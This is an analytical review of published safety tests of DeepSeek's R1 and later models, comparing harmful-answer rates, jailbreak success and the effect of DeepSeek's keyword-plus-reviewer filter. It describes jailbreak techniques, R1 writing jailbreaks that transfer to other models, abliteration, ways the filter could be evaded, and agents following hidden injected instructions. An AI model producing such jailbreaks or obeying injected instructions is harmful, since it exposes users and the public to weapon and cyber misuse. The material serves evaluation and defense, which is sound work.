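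Clark said the tests were kept private because developers could train their models to do well on public questions. He wrote that some public tests had made R1-0528 look closer to the best American models than it was. This justifies withholding the questions, but not omitting how the testers asked them or results for other companies' models. Anthropic shares its full biological risk assessments of Claude with outside testing partners, but it has not said whether anyone outside the company reviewed its results for R1.

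## Later tests by academics and the US government

Researchers in Canada, Spain and China tested DeepSeek's reasoning models in 2025, as did the US government. The academics described their methods more fully than most of the first testers had, and two groups gave separate results for chemical and biological requests. Without a jailbreak, R1 gave harmful answers to 46 percent of these requests in one test, and R1-0528 gave harmful answers to 40 percent in the other.

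### Chemical and biological requests

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, put 200 HarmBench requests directly to R1. Most of the team worked at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal. They put the same requests to DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, and to two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. They evaluated the responses with Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

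In the category of chemical and biological weapons and drugs, Llama Guard marked 46.4 percent of R1's answers as harmful. The rate was 7.1 percent for Llama and 3.6 percent for both V3 and Gemma. The researchers published only percentages, but the counts in the table match them and are consistent with the published overall rates.

| HarmBench category | Requests | R1 | V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
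|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons and drugs | 28 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion | 40 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Illegal activities | 58 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Harassment and bullying | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All harmful answers | 200 | 60 (30.0%) | 36 (18.0%) | 27 (13.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |

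The test included only 28 chemical and biological requests, so R1's rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 28 to 66 percent. The difference between R1 and V3 is much better established. Both models received the same requests, and if they were equally likely to give harmful answers, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests.

R1 also gave harmful answers to almost half of the chemical and biological requests but to only one of the 19 harassment requests, even though a harmful chemical or biological answer could do far more damage.

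Cisco left out a baseline for direct requests, which the overall rate of 30 percent provides. If Cisco drew its 50 requests from the same 200, R1 would probably have given harmful answers to about 15 of them without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks would then account for the other 35 of Cisco's 50 successes. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different judges.

The chemical and biological results also make R1 look more unusual than Cisco's test did. In Cisco's test, R1, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o reportedly did equally badly on such requests after a program had searched for jailbreaks. When Marjanović and colleagues asked directly, without jailbreaks, R1 gave 13 harmful answers and Llama gave two. Their Llama was much smaller than Cisco's, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is good evidence that R1 was unusually willing to answer direct requests of this kind.

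Llama Guard classified 140 of R1's 200 answers as not harmful. Some of these may have been vague or evasive, but the researchers also describe outright refusals. R1 refused to encourage bullying, and when asked for help with ransomware, it refused and warned of the legal consequences. This is further evidence that Dario Amodei exaggerated when he said that R1 had no blocks at all.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the team used Llama Guard instead of HarmBench's own judge and reported no human check of its verdicts. The team also did not make clear whether Llama Guard judged only R1's final answers or its visible reasoning as well. If it judged both, R1 had more opportunities to fail than models that show no reasoning. The team did not mention having a chemist or biologist read the 13 answers.

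A Chinese test had broadly similar results. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, covers many abilities of reasoning models and includes a small safety test. The team wrote 20 new prompts for each category of harm. R1-0528 gave harmful answers to eight of the 20 chemical and biological prompts (40 percent), and OpenAI's o3 to one (5 percent).

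| Model | Harmful answers | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |
| o3 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1–25% |

On a paired test, chance would produce a difference this large 1.6 percent of the time if o3's one harmful answer was to a prompt that R1-0528 also answered harmfully, and 3.9 percent of the time if it was not. The team ran most of its problems four times, so the counts of eight and one harmful answers may be averages.

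New prompts have an advantage over HarmBench because developers are unlikely to have trained their models on them. HarmBench had been public for almost a year when DeepSeek released R1. R1-0528 did about as badly on the new prompts as the original R1 had on HarmBench, although the two tests used different versions of the model and different judges.

The FlagEval team scored answers with StrongREJECT, a method that accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused. Anthropic's test counted only refusals, and the same model, R1-0528, answered 20 of 24 questions. The different scoring methods may explain much of the difference between the two results.

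The team is from a Beijing research institute, which, unlike the commercial testers, has no obvious reason to make a celebrated Chinese model look worse than an American one.

### Reasoning training as a possible cause

R1 gave 24 more harmful answers than V3 across the 200 requests. The chemical and biological category accounted for 12 of those, though it contained only 14 percent of the requests. Something about the way DeepSeek made R1 left it much more prone than V3 to giving harmful answers in this area in particular.

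Cisco had suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, might have damaged R1's safeguards. The gap between R1 and V3 seems to support this, and Marjanović and colleagues wrote that the gap raised questions about the safety of reasoning training. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, an academic study from March 2025, also found R1 riskier than V3.

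However, Marjanović and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's last rounds of training for R1 started again from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had not yet learned to behave as a chatbot. R1 therefore did not start with V3's finished safety training, so the reasoning training could not have damaged it. R1 may have received less safety training than V3. The researchers called its weakness "unsurprising" because it had not had much safety training.

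OpenAI's results favour this explanation, because its o3 is also a reasoning model but gave one harmful answer where R1-0528 gave eight. Ticong (2025) mentions in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If Huawei's claim is accurate, others could add the missing safeguards after DeepSeek had finished training the model.

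A later pair of DeepSeek models shows a similar gap. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports the following attack success rates, averaged over six subjects that do not include chemistry or biology:

| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

Speciale gave harmful answers to direct requests about 35 times as often as the other model, although the two share a name and a developer. This is further evidence that DeepSeek can make a well-guarded model but does not always do so.

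### Direct requests and OpenAI's filter

Researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain ran a much larger test at almost the same time as the first security firms (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*). OpenAI had given them early access to o3-mini, a small reasoning model, as part of its safety testing programme. They began testing it on 21 January 2025 and a DeepSeek model a week later.

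A program called ASTRAL had written their prompts the previous November. It combined 14 harmful subjects with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert, and wrote three prompts for each combination:

14 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 1,260

The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to label the answers. They then read every answer labelled "unsafe" or "unknown", and three of them discussed the borderline cases until they agreed.

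| Result | DeepSeek | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe by GPT-3.5 | 161 | 20 |
| Of these, confirmed by the researchers | 148 | 13 |
| Labelled unknown, then confirmed as unsafe | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Total confirmed as unsafe | 151 (11.98%) | 15 (1.19%) |
| Stopped by OpenAI's filter | Not applicable | 565 (44.8%) |

The researchers did not read the answers that GPT-3.5 had labelled safe, so both totals could be too low. The totals are still more reliable than automated labels alone, because the researchers removed 13 false alarms for DeepSeek and seven for o3-mini by reading answers.

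DeepSeek-R1 gave 151 unsafe answers, ten times as many as OpenAI's o3-mini. However, OpenAI's filter rejected 565 of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted all of these as safe. Of the 695 prompts that got through, o3-mini answered 15 unsafely, or 2.2 percent. The blocked prompts were probably the most blatant, and nobody knows how o3-mini would have handled them. To match DeepSeek-R1's total, it would have had to answer 136 of the blocked prompts unsafely, or 24 percent.

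The test therefore compared OpenAI's whole service with a bare DeepSeek model running on the researchers' own server. That is a reasonable comparison for a business choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that o3-mini itself was ten times safer.

The researchers' earlier work allows a fairer comparison. They had put the same 1,260 prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-4o when OpenAI had no such filter, and GPT-3.5 labelled 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's unsafe. It labelled 161 of DeepSeek-R1's answers unsafe, before anyone read them. With no filter on either side, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely as GPT-4o to give an answer that GPT-3.5 labelled unsafe, a clear difference but a much smaller one than in the headline.

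Arrieta and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, not the full model, because larger models would not run on their equipment. Their paper's title and conclusions call it DeepSeek-R1, so a reader could easily take the 12 percent as a result for the full model.

None of the 14 categories was specifically for chemical or biological weapons. The closest were one for drugs, weapons and banned substances and one for terrorism and organized crime. Terrorism was among the categories with the most unsafe answers, though financial crime had more. One example answer in the paper's appendix concerns biology. It lists broad ways of spreading disease in a war zone, each in a sentence, and then condemns them. The researchers counted it as unsafe, although it contains nothing that would help a person produce or release a pathogen.

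Their results by writing style may help explain R1's weakness on chemistry and biology. Prompts that used technical language or role-play produced the most unsafe answers from DeepSeek's model, while prompts in slang or uncommon dialects produced only about 8 percent of the unsafe answers. Requests about chemistry and biology tend to use technical terms, so a model whose safeguards are weaker against scientific-sounding questions would do especially badly on them. Nobody has tested this explanation on the full R1.

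### Results under attack

Marjanović and colleagues also tested jailbreaks written by R1. They showed R1 four existing jailbreaks from a public collection and asked it to produce new ones for HarmBench requests. They then tried the new jailbreaks on the same four models, again using Llama Guard to evaluate the responses.

| Model | Direct requests | With R1's jailbreaks | Increase in percentage points |
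|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% | 42.5 |
| V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% | 72.5 |

With jailbreaks, R1's rate of harmful answers more than doubled, which confirms that its safeguards were easy to get past. But the jailbreaks worked slightly better on Llama and Gemma. Gemma gave harmful answers to only one of 200 direct requests but to 146 of them with a jailbreak, so a model's resistance to direct requests is a poor guide to its resistance to jailbreaks.

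R1 was far more likely than the two small models to give a harmful answer to a direct request, but with a suitable jailbreak, all four models gave harmful answers about equally often. The researchers did not break down the jailbreak results by category, so the results do not show how often the jailbreaks worked on chemical and biological requests.

R1's rate of 72.5 percent is lower than the 100 percent that Cisco reported, probably because Cisco's program kept searching for a jailbreak that worked. Marjanović and colleagues describe generating jailbreaks and trying them, but they don't describe a search like Cisco's. R1 could also rewrite malicious requests well enough to get past the safeguards of other companies' models, so its weaknesses might affect people who never use it to answer a harmful question.

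*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared the two families under several attacks. Larger DeepSeek models were easier to jailbreak than smaller ones. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were generally harder to jailbreak than the DeepSeek models, but one attack, TAP-T, succeeded more often against GPT-4 Turbo (57.7 percent of the time) than against the DeepSeek models (36.9 to 52.8 percent). In TAP-T, a program develops jailbreaks on one model and then tries them on others.

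The FlagEval team's jailbreaks were much less effective. R1-0528 gave harmful answers to 38 of 96 jailbreak prompts (39.6 percent), compared with 30 percent of the direct prompts. The US government soon reported a rate of 94 percent for the same model with jailbreaks.

### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. On 30 September 2025, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 alongside four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

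According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of "overtly malicious requests" when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This is the strongest later evidence that jailbreaks work much more often on R1 than on American models. The gap is wider than the one between R1 and o1-preview in Cisco's test.

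The announcement gives no rate for the original R1, but it describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, which implies that the original did no better. Ticong's article on the full report gives rates of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek under public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models. R1-0528's 94 percent is just below that range, so the article and the announcement may describe different measurements.

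The announcement also does not identify the requests, the judge or the jailbreak, or say whether any requests concerned biology or chemistry. Ticong's examples are phishing and malware. The 94 percent figure is therefore good evidence that R1-0528's safeguards were weak in general, but it is not a rate specific to biological or chemical weapons.

Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' services. This can be true only of the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. For DeepSeek, it means the company's filter did not affect the results. If CAISI used the closed American models through their developers' normal services, the developers' filters may have contributed to the low rate of 8 percent, as OpenAI's filter did in the Spanish test.

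Filters cannot explain the whole gap, because gpt-oss has open weights too. If the 8 percent is an average over all four American models, gpt-oss would have answered 32 percent of the requests if the other three refused everything, and less otherwise. Either rate is far below 94 percent. But the jailbreak that NBC News reported a few weeks later nearly always worked on gpt-oss, so the low rate may hold only for the jailbreak CAISI used.

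The gap in the September 2025 evaluation partly reflects improvements in American models after R1's release, so it does not show how far R1 lagged behind them when it came out. OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss in August 2025, more than six months after R1. In Cisco's January test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had done nearly as badly as R1.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that, in the same evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. This figure is easy to confuse with the jailbreak result, but it concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email. An attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads, and the agent follows them without its user's knowledge. This is a serious flaw, but the figure does not measure whether a model will explain how to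 make a weapon.

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, presented the evaluation in openly political terms, describing it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk reported that it called the results preliminary, said that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and added that it was not declaring any model superior in general.

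Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He develops uncensored AI models, so he has a stake in the argument. He objected that CAISI had used private tests that nobody could reproduce and had not tested other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He argued that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak because the company spent less on safety training, and that open models in general have fewer safeguards.

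His point about comparison models is strong. CAISI did include one open-weight model, gpt-oss, but R1's jailbreaks had worked on Llama and Gemma as often as on R1 itself. The FlagEval team also concluded that open-weight reasoning models in general may be more vulnerable. CAISI's results show that R1-0528 was much easier to jailbreak than four leading American models, but not that it was unusual among open-weight models.

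Hartford did, however, list the jailbreak finding among the things the evaluation had demonstrated. The political framing is a good reason to distrust Lutnick's conclusions about American dominance, but the main finding on jailbreaks agrees with Cisco's result.

CAISI has since published much more about how it runs such tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company and describes separate sets of requests for hacking and biology. The hacking set has 30 requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. For each model, the testers try 30 public jailbreaks and report the most effective one. Other language models judge whether each answer fully complies, and a second score measures the amount of relevant detail. The biology set assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy". CAISI may not have used the same methods in 2025.

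The second score shows why a compliance rate can mislead. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a model may comply with a jailbroken request but answer more vaguely than it normally would. If R1-0528 behaved the same way, some of the answers counted in the 94 percent would have been of little use.

The 2026 assessment also notes that prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads such a model can alter its weights to remove its tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration. This applies to R1 as much as to GLM-5.2, and better refusal training by DeepSeek would not prevent abliteration.

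### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek has since made its models much better at refusing direct requests. *Security Stress Test*, a post by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in tests covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. This suggests that DeepSeek was able to largely fix the weakness Marjanović and colleagues found in R1, which readily answered plain questions about chemical and biological weapons.

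In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models it tested, which probably included DeepSeek's V4. CAISI described the questions as sensitive but not as overtly malicious, so a model could refuse everything in FAR.AI's direct test and still answer many of them.

Jailbreaks still worked as well as before. Using methods that require little skill, FAR.AI's testers got past V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area they tested, including CBRN weapons. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes, much as KELA's old ChatGPT jailbreak had worked on R1.

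## DeepSeek's own safety figures and the effect of its filter

On 17 September 2025, almost eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published its own safety tests of the model. They are in the supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), which appeared in *Nature* and expands on the original R1 paper. When DeepSeek attached jailbreaks to its test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time without the company's filter and 4.3 percent with it.

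DeepSeek's researchers added details about safety after comments from peer reviewers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They did at least some of the testing after R1's release in January 2025, since they copied comparison scores from a public leaderboard that April. The figures therefore don't show how much DeepSeek knew about R1's weaknesses when it released the model.

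DeepSeek also wrote many of the questions, chose the judge and built the filter. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by an AI governance researcher who had published a critique of the Nature paper, recommends independent auditing of such research. Without an audit, the results unfavorable to DeepSeek are the easiest to believe, because the company had no reason to exaggerate them.

### How the filter works

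DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. It runs outside the model, in the company's own service, and has two steps:

1. After each round of a conversation, a program compares the user's message with a fixed list of keywords. If any of them match, it flags the conversation.
2. The system sends the flagged conversation to V3, DeepSeek's earlier model, along with 11 written standards. V3 analyses the answer and lists the standards it breaks, and the system uses this review to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

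The sixth standard, on weapons, prohibits methods for terrorism and advice on making dangerous items, including weapons, ammunition, drugs and "controlled biochemicals". The first standard warns V3 that users may try jailbreaks or role-play, and tells it to count unsafe content as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer. Some other standards have little to do with physical danger. One prohibits predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes in the next six months, and another requires answers to follow local laws and policies.

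The keyword list is probably the weakest part of the filter, because V3 reviews only the conversations it flags. A question about a pathogen in purely technical language might contain none of the keywords. DeepSeek described the list only as common terms from "ethical and safety scenarios" and did not report how many harmful questions the list missed. The review also happens after R1 has answered, so a user might see part of an answer before the system withdraws it.

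### HarmBench and the copyright explanation

DeepSeek ran R1 and five other models on HarmBench, which Cisco had also used. The safety score is the percentage of requests that did not get an unsafe response. DeepSeek reported scores for R1 and V3 both with and without its filter. It could not switch off other companies' filters, so the scores for their models reflect any filters that were active.

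| Model | Score with DeepSeek's filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| R1, reasoning and final answer | 89.3% | 35.0% |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 96.3% | 58.0% |
| V3 | 96.0% | 67.0% |

| Other models | Score |
|---|---|
| o1 | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% |

R1 did better than all of the other companies' models when its filter was on, but far worse than any of them when it was off. DeepSeek blamed the low score of 35 percent on R1's failure to refuse requests about intellectual property, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". If this is the main reason, the score is weak evidence of how R1 handles requests about weapons.

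A quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests concern copyright. If DeepSeek used all 400 and R1 failed every copyright request, those failures would account for 25 of the 65 percentage points that R1 lost. The other 40 points would mean that R1 also failed 53 percent (40 ÷ 75) of the remaining requests.

However, DeepSeek probably used 300 requests. All ten of its HarmBench scores match a whole number of requests out of 300. For example, 35.0 percent is 105 requests and 72.7 percent is 218. A set of 400 could not produce 72.7 percent, because 290 out of 400 is 72.5 percent and 291 is 72.75 percent, which rounds to 72.8. The most natural set of 300 that includes song lyrics is HarmBench's 200 standard requests and 100 copyright requests, without the 100 that come with background text.

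On that assumption, R1 gave 195 unsafe responses without the filter. Even if it failed all 100 copyright requests, it also failed 95 of the other 200:

(195 − 100) ÷ 200 = 47.5%

Copyright requests alone can't explain R1's score of 35 percent. At most 100 of the 300 text requests could have been about copyright, whichever ones DeepSeek used, so R1 must have failed about half or more of the others.

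The copyright explanation fits R1's final answers better. With the reasoning hidden, the number of unsafe responses falls from 195 to 126. If R1 failed all 100 copyright requests, it failed only 26 of the other 200, or 13 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because R1 is unlikely to have failed every copyright request. Marjanović and colleagues found 60 harmful answers from R1 on 200 standard requests, and 36 from V3. If DeepSeek's test had the same results on those requests, 66 of R1's 126 unsafe answers, or about half, were about copyright, as were 63 of V3's 99. The two models could plausibly fail copyright requests at similar rates, since DeepSeek built both from the same base model.

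The estimate is rough because the two teams used different judges. DeepSeek found HarmBench's own judge unreliable and used GPT-4o instead.

Hiding the reasoning made a large difference, which suggests that R1 often wrote something unsafe in its reasoning before giving an acceptable answer. Anyone who runs R1 can read the reasoning too, so a final refusal to answer a question about a weapon would be little protection if the details were already in the reasoning. DeepSeek did not publish the reasoning or say which subjects it covered.

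The filter's results also raise a doubt about the copyright explanation. The filter reduced the number of unsafe responses from 195 to 32. If 100 of the original 195 were about copyright, it must have stopped at least 68 of those. But none of the 11 standards mentions copyright, except perhaps the general one about local laws, and a request for love song lyrics is unlikely to contain a safety keyword. Either the filter covers more than DeepSeek described, or R1 failed fewer than 100 copyright requests.

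DeepSeek also pointed to R1's good results on other safety tests. R1 scored between 94.8 and 97.5 percent on five of them, but the models' scores on these tests differ little. On Simple Safety Tests, which includes questions about illegal items and physical harm, every model scored at least 95 percent. Another of the five measures social bias. R1 averaged 95.0 percent across all six tests, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 94.6. This average is therefore weak evidence about biological and chemical weapons.

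### DeepSeek's own questions

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 categories. It translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. GPT-4o sorted the responses into three groups: unsafe answers, safe answers that acknowledged the risks, and refusals, which include answers the filter withdrew. DeepSeek reported that people agreed with GPT-4o on more than 95 percent of a sample.

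The researchers then made a jailbreak test by randomly attaching prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks to the same questions. The table shows both sets of results.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Refused, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
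| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

On direct requests, R1 without its filter gave 282 unsafe answers and GPT-4o gave 246. By a simple statistical test, two equally unsafe models would show a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 120 unsafe answers and was clearly safer than either.

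The filter reduced R1's unsafe answers from 282 to 95, but it also reduced safe answers from 775 to 719. It removed about three safe answers for every ten unsafe ones. Claude had a similar unsafe rate but refused only 3.6 percent of the questions, compared with 27.3 percent for R1 with its filter.

A filter that starts with a keyword list might be expected to fail in less common languages. DeepSeek tested this by translating its questions into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. The filter raised R1's score in every language, and its overall score rose from 74.2 to 85.9 percent of the possible points. The same scoring applied to the Chinese and English results gives a similar gain, from about 74 to 86 percent. (In this test a higher score is better, so the 85.9 here has nothing to do with the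 85.9 percent unsafe rate under jailbreaks.)

None of the 28 categories is specific to biological or chemical weapons. The closest are "Violence" and "Threats to National Security", but DeepSeek published results only for four broad groups of categories. The relevant group, illegal and criminal behaviour, has 440 questions in 11 categories, which also include gambling, pornography and crimes involving animals.

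DeepSeek wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour. This is true only with the filter, which reduced R1's unsafe rate in this group from 28.9 to 6.6 percent. Without it, R1 had the highest unsafe rate of any model tested, above GPT-4o's 22.5 percent. The filter removed 77 percent of the unsafe answers in this group, more than in the other three, but this result doesn't show how well it handles questions about weapons.

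### Jailbreaks with and without the filter

In DeepSeek's own tests, jailbreaks raised the unfiltered R1's unsafe rate from 25.2 to 85.9 percent. The higher rate agrees well with the outside tests, including Cisco's 100 percent and the 94 percent that NIST reported for R1-0528. DeepSeek's result is the best confirmation that the original R1 was easy to jailbreak, because the company used different questions, jailbreaks and judging, and had an interest in making R1 look safe.

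DeepSeek argued that open-source models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no risk control system. That does not explain why R1 did so much worse than V3, which had an unsafe rate of 36.4 percent, because neither model had a filter in this comparison. When Marjanović and colleagues tried jailbreaks written by R1, the gap between the two models was only 6.5 percentage points. Part of the gap in DeepSeek's test may come from R1's visible reasoning, because DeepSeek did not make clear whether GPT-4o judged it. Still, DeepSeek's result is evidence that R1 was unusually easy to jailbreak, even for a model with open weights.

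With the filter on, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 4.3 percent, about half its rate of 8.5 percent for direct requests. The jailbreaks seem to have made the questions easier to catch, probably because they often add suspicious terms of their own, so the keyword list flags more conversations. V3 also has explicit instructions to look for jailbreaks. This probably causes few problems for legitimate users, since few of them would attach a jailbreak to an ordinary question.

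The 4.3 percent figure applies to a single attempt with a jailbreak chosen at random from a fixed collection, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 4.3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.957²⁰, or about 58 percent. The real chance could be lower, since some questions might never get past the filter. A program like Cisco's would be a harder test than DeepSeek's random pairing, but DeepSeek did not report testing its filter against one.

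### How each tester reached the model

The filter changed the result of DeepSeek's jailbreak test by more than 80 percentage points, and it applies in DeepSeek's app but not when someone runs the downloaded weights. An outside result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers accessed the model. The table summarizes what is known about the tests of R1 and related models.

| Tester | Route to the model | DeepSeek's filter |
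|---|---|---|
| Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania | Not stated | Unknown |
| KELA | DeepSeek's chatbot, at least for the request that used its web search | Probably active |
| Unit 42 | A distilled open model, for its published examples | Probably absent |
| The Wall Street Journal | DeepSeek's chatbot, probably in the app or on the website | Probably active |
| Arrieta and colleagues | A distilled model on their own server | Absent |
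| CAISI | The weights, on its own computers, according to Ticong | Absent |
| Enkrypt AI, CalypsoAI, Adversa AI, Anthropic, Marjanović and colleagues, the FlagEval team | Not established | Unknown |

"Probably active" assumes that DeepSeek already had the filter in early 2025, since its report does not say when the company introduced it.

If a tester gets a harmful answer through DeepSeek's own service, both the model and the filter have failed, as may have happened with the Journal's biological attack plan. A harmful answer from the downloaded weights is a failure of the model alone, and the service might have withdrawn the same answer. A refusal through the service may have come from either the model or the filter.

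DeepSeek's figures cast doubt on Unit 42's assumption that the web-hosted versions would respond in the same way as the distilled model it tested. R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbroken questions one-twentieth as often with the filter as without it. However, Unit 42 built up its requests over several messages, and DeepSeek did not report testing its filter on such conversations.

Besides using DeepSeek's app or running a private copy, people can buy access to R1 from other companies that run it on their own servers. A reader of Cisco's post noted that Amazon and Nvidia were already offering it. Their customers do not get DeepSeek's filter, although the host may add its own. DeepSeek recommended that developers who offer R1 build a similar system, and it published V3's review instructions for them to adapt, but they are not required to do so.

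### The service or the bare model

One view is that safety tests should judge the service a company sells. Most people who use a chatbot never download its weights, and the full R1 is too large for an ordinary computer. Companies such as OpenAI also rely on filters, so comparing their complete services with an unprotected R1 puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage. R1 with its filter had an unsafe rate of 8.5 percent on DeepSeek's direct questions, about the same as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another of Cisco's readers argued that adding guardrails to an AI product is simple and that tests without them "can lead to wrong conclusions".

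The opposing position is that once anyone can download the model, only its safety without the filter matters. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American. The number of people who downloaded it may be smaller, but the figure shows that the weights had spread widely. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could choose a copy without the filter, so the filter's success rate would not matter to them.

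This view has support from within China as well as from DeepSeek's American rivals. A technical standards body under China's internet regulator warned that releasing the weights of such models would "widen their impact and complicate repairs", according to Open Source For You's *R1 And Qwen2.5 Models Susceptible To Malicious Jailbreaks, Says DeepSeek*.

For biological and chemical weapons, the second position is stronger. A filter is useful against impulsive or unskilled people who use the most convenient chatbot, and there may be many more of them than determined attackers. But the harm from one successful attack could be enormous, and a person willing to spend months on a weapon would be willing to find an unfiltered copy of R1. DeepSeek's figures for the service therefore do not resolve concerns about the weights.

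However, the same argument also makes the bare model's refusals less important. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) points out that people who download a model can potentially remove those too. The risk from someone who can do that depends on how much knowledge about making a weapon the model contains, which DeepSeek's safety report does not test.

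## What each probe counted as harm

On 31 January 2025, Cisco reported that its attack worked on 100 percent of harmful requests to R1, and Enkrypt AI reported a rate of 13 percent for chemical, biological and hacking questions. Each team chose its own requests, way of asking and rule for what counted as harm, as did everyone who tested the model afterwards.

| Probe | Requests | Attack | What counted as success | Judge | Accuracy check | Published rate |
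|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 50 from HarmBench | Automated search for jailbreaks | An affirmative answer | Refusal-detecting software and people | None reported | 100% |
| Enkrypt AI | Unstated number on chemistry, biology and hacking | Unclear, possibly none | "CBRN information" | Not stated | None reported | 13% |
| KELA, Unit 42, CalypsoAI, Adversa AI | Their own | Mostly jailbreaks | An answer the firm considered harmful | The firm | None reported for weapons | None |
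| The Wall Street Journal | Its own | Jailbreaks | An answer the newspaper considered harmful | Apparently the reporter | None reported | None |
| Anthropic (R1-0528) | 24 expert-level questions on biological weapons | Apparently none | No refusal | Not stated | None reported | 83% |
| Marjanović and colleagues | 28 chemical and biological ones from HarmBench | None | Harmful content | Llama Guard | None reported | 46% |
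| Arrieta and colleagues (distilled model) | 1,260 on 14 subjects | None | Unsafe content | GPT-3.5, then the researchers | None reported | 12% |
| FlagEval team (R1-0528) | 20 new chemical and biological ones | None | Specific, convincing harmful content | StrongREJECT | None reported | 40% |
| CAISI, 2025 (R1-0528) | Overtly malicious requests | A common jailbreak | Answering the request | Not stated in the announcement | None reported | 94% |
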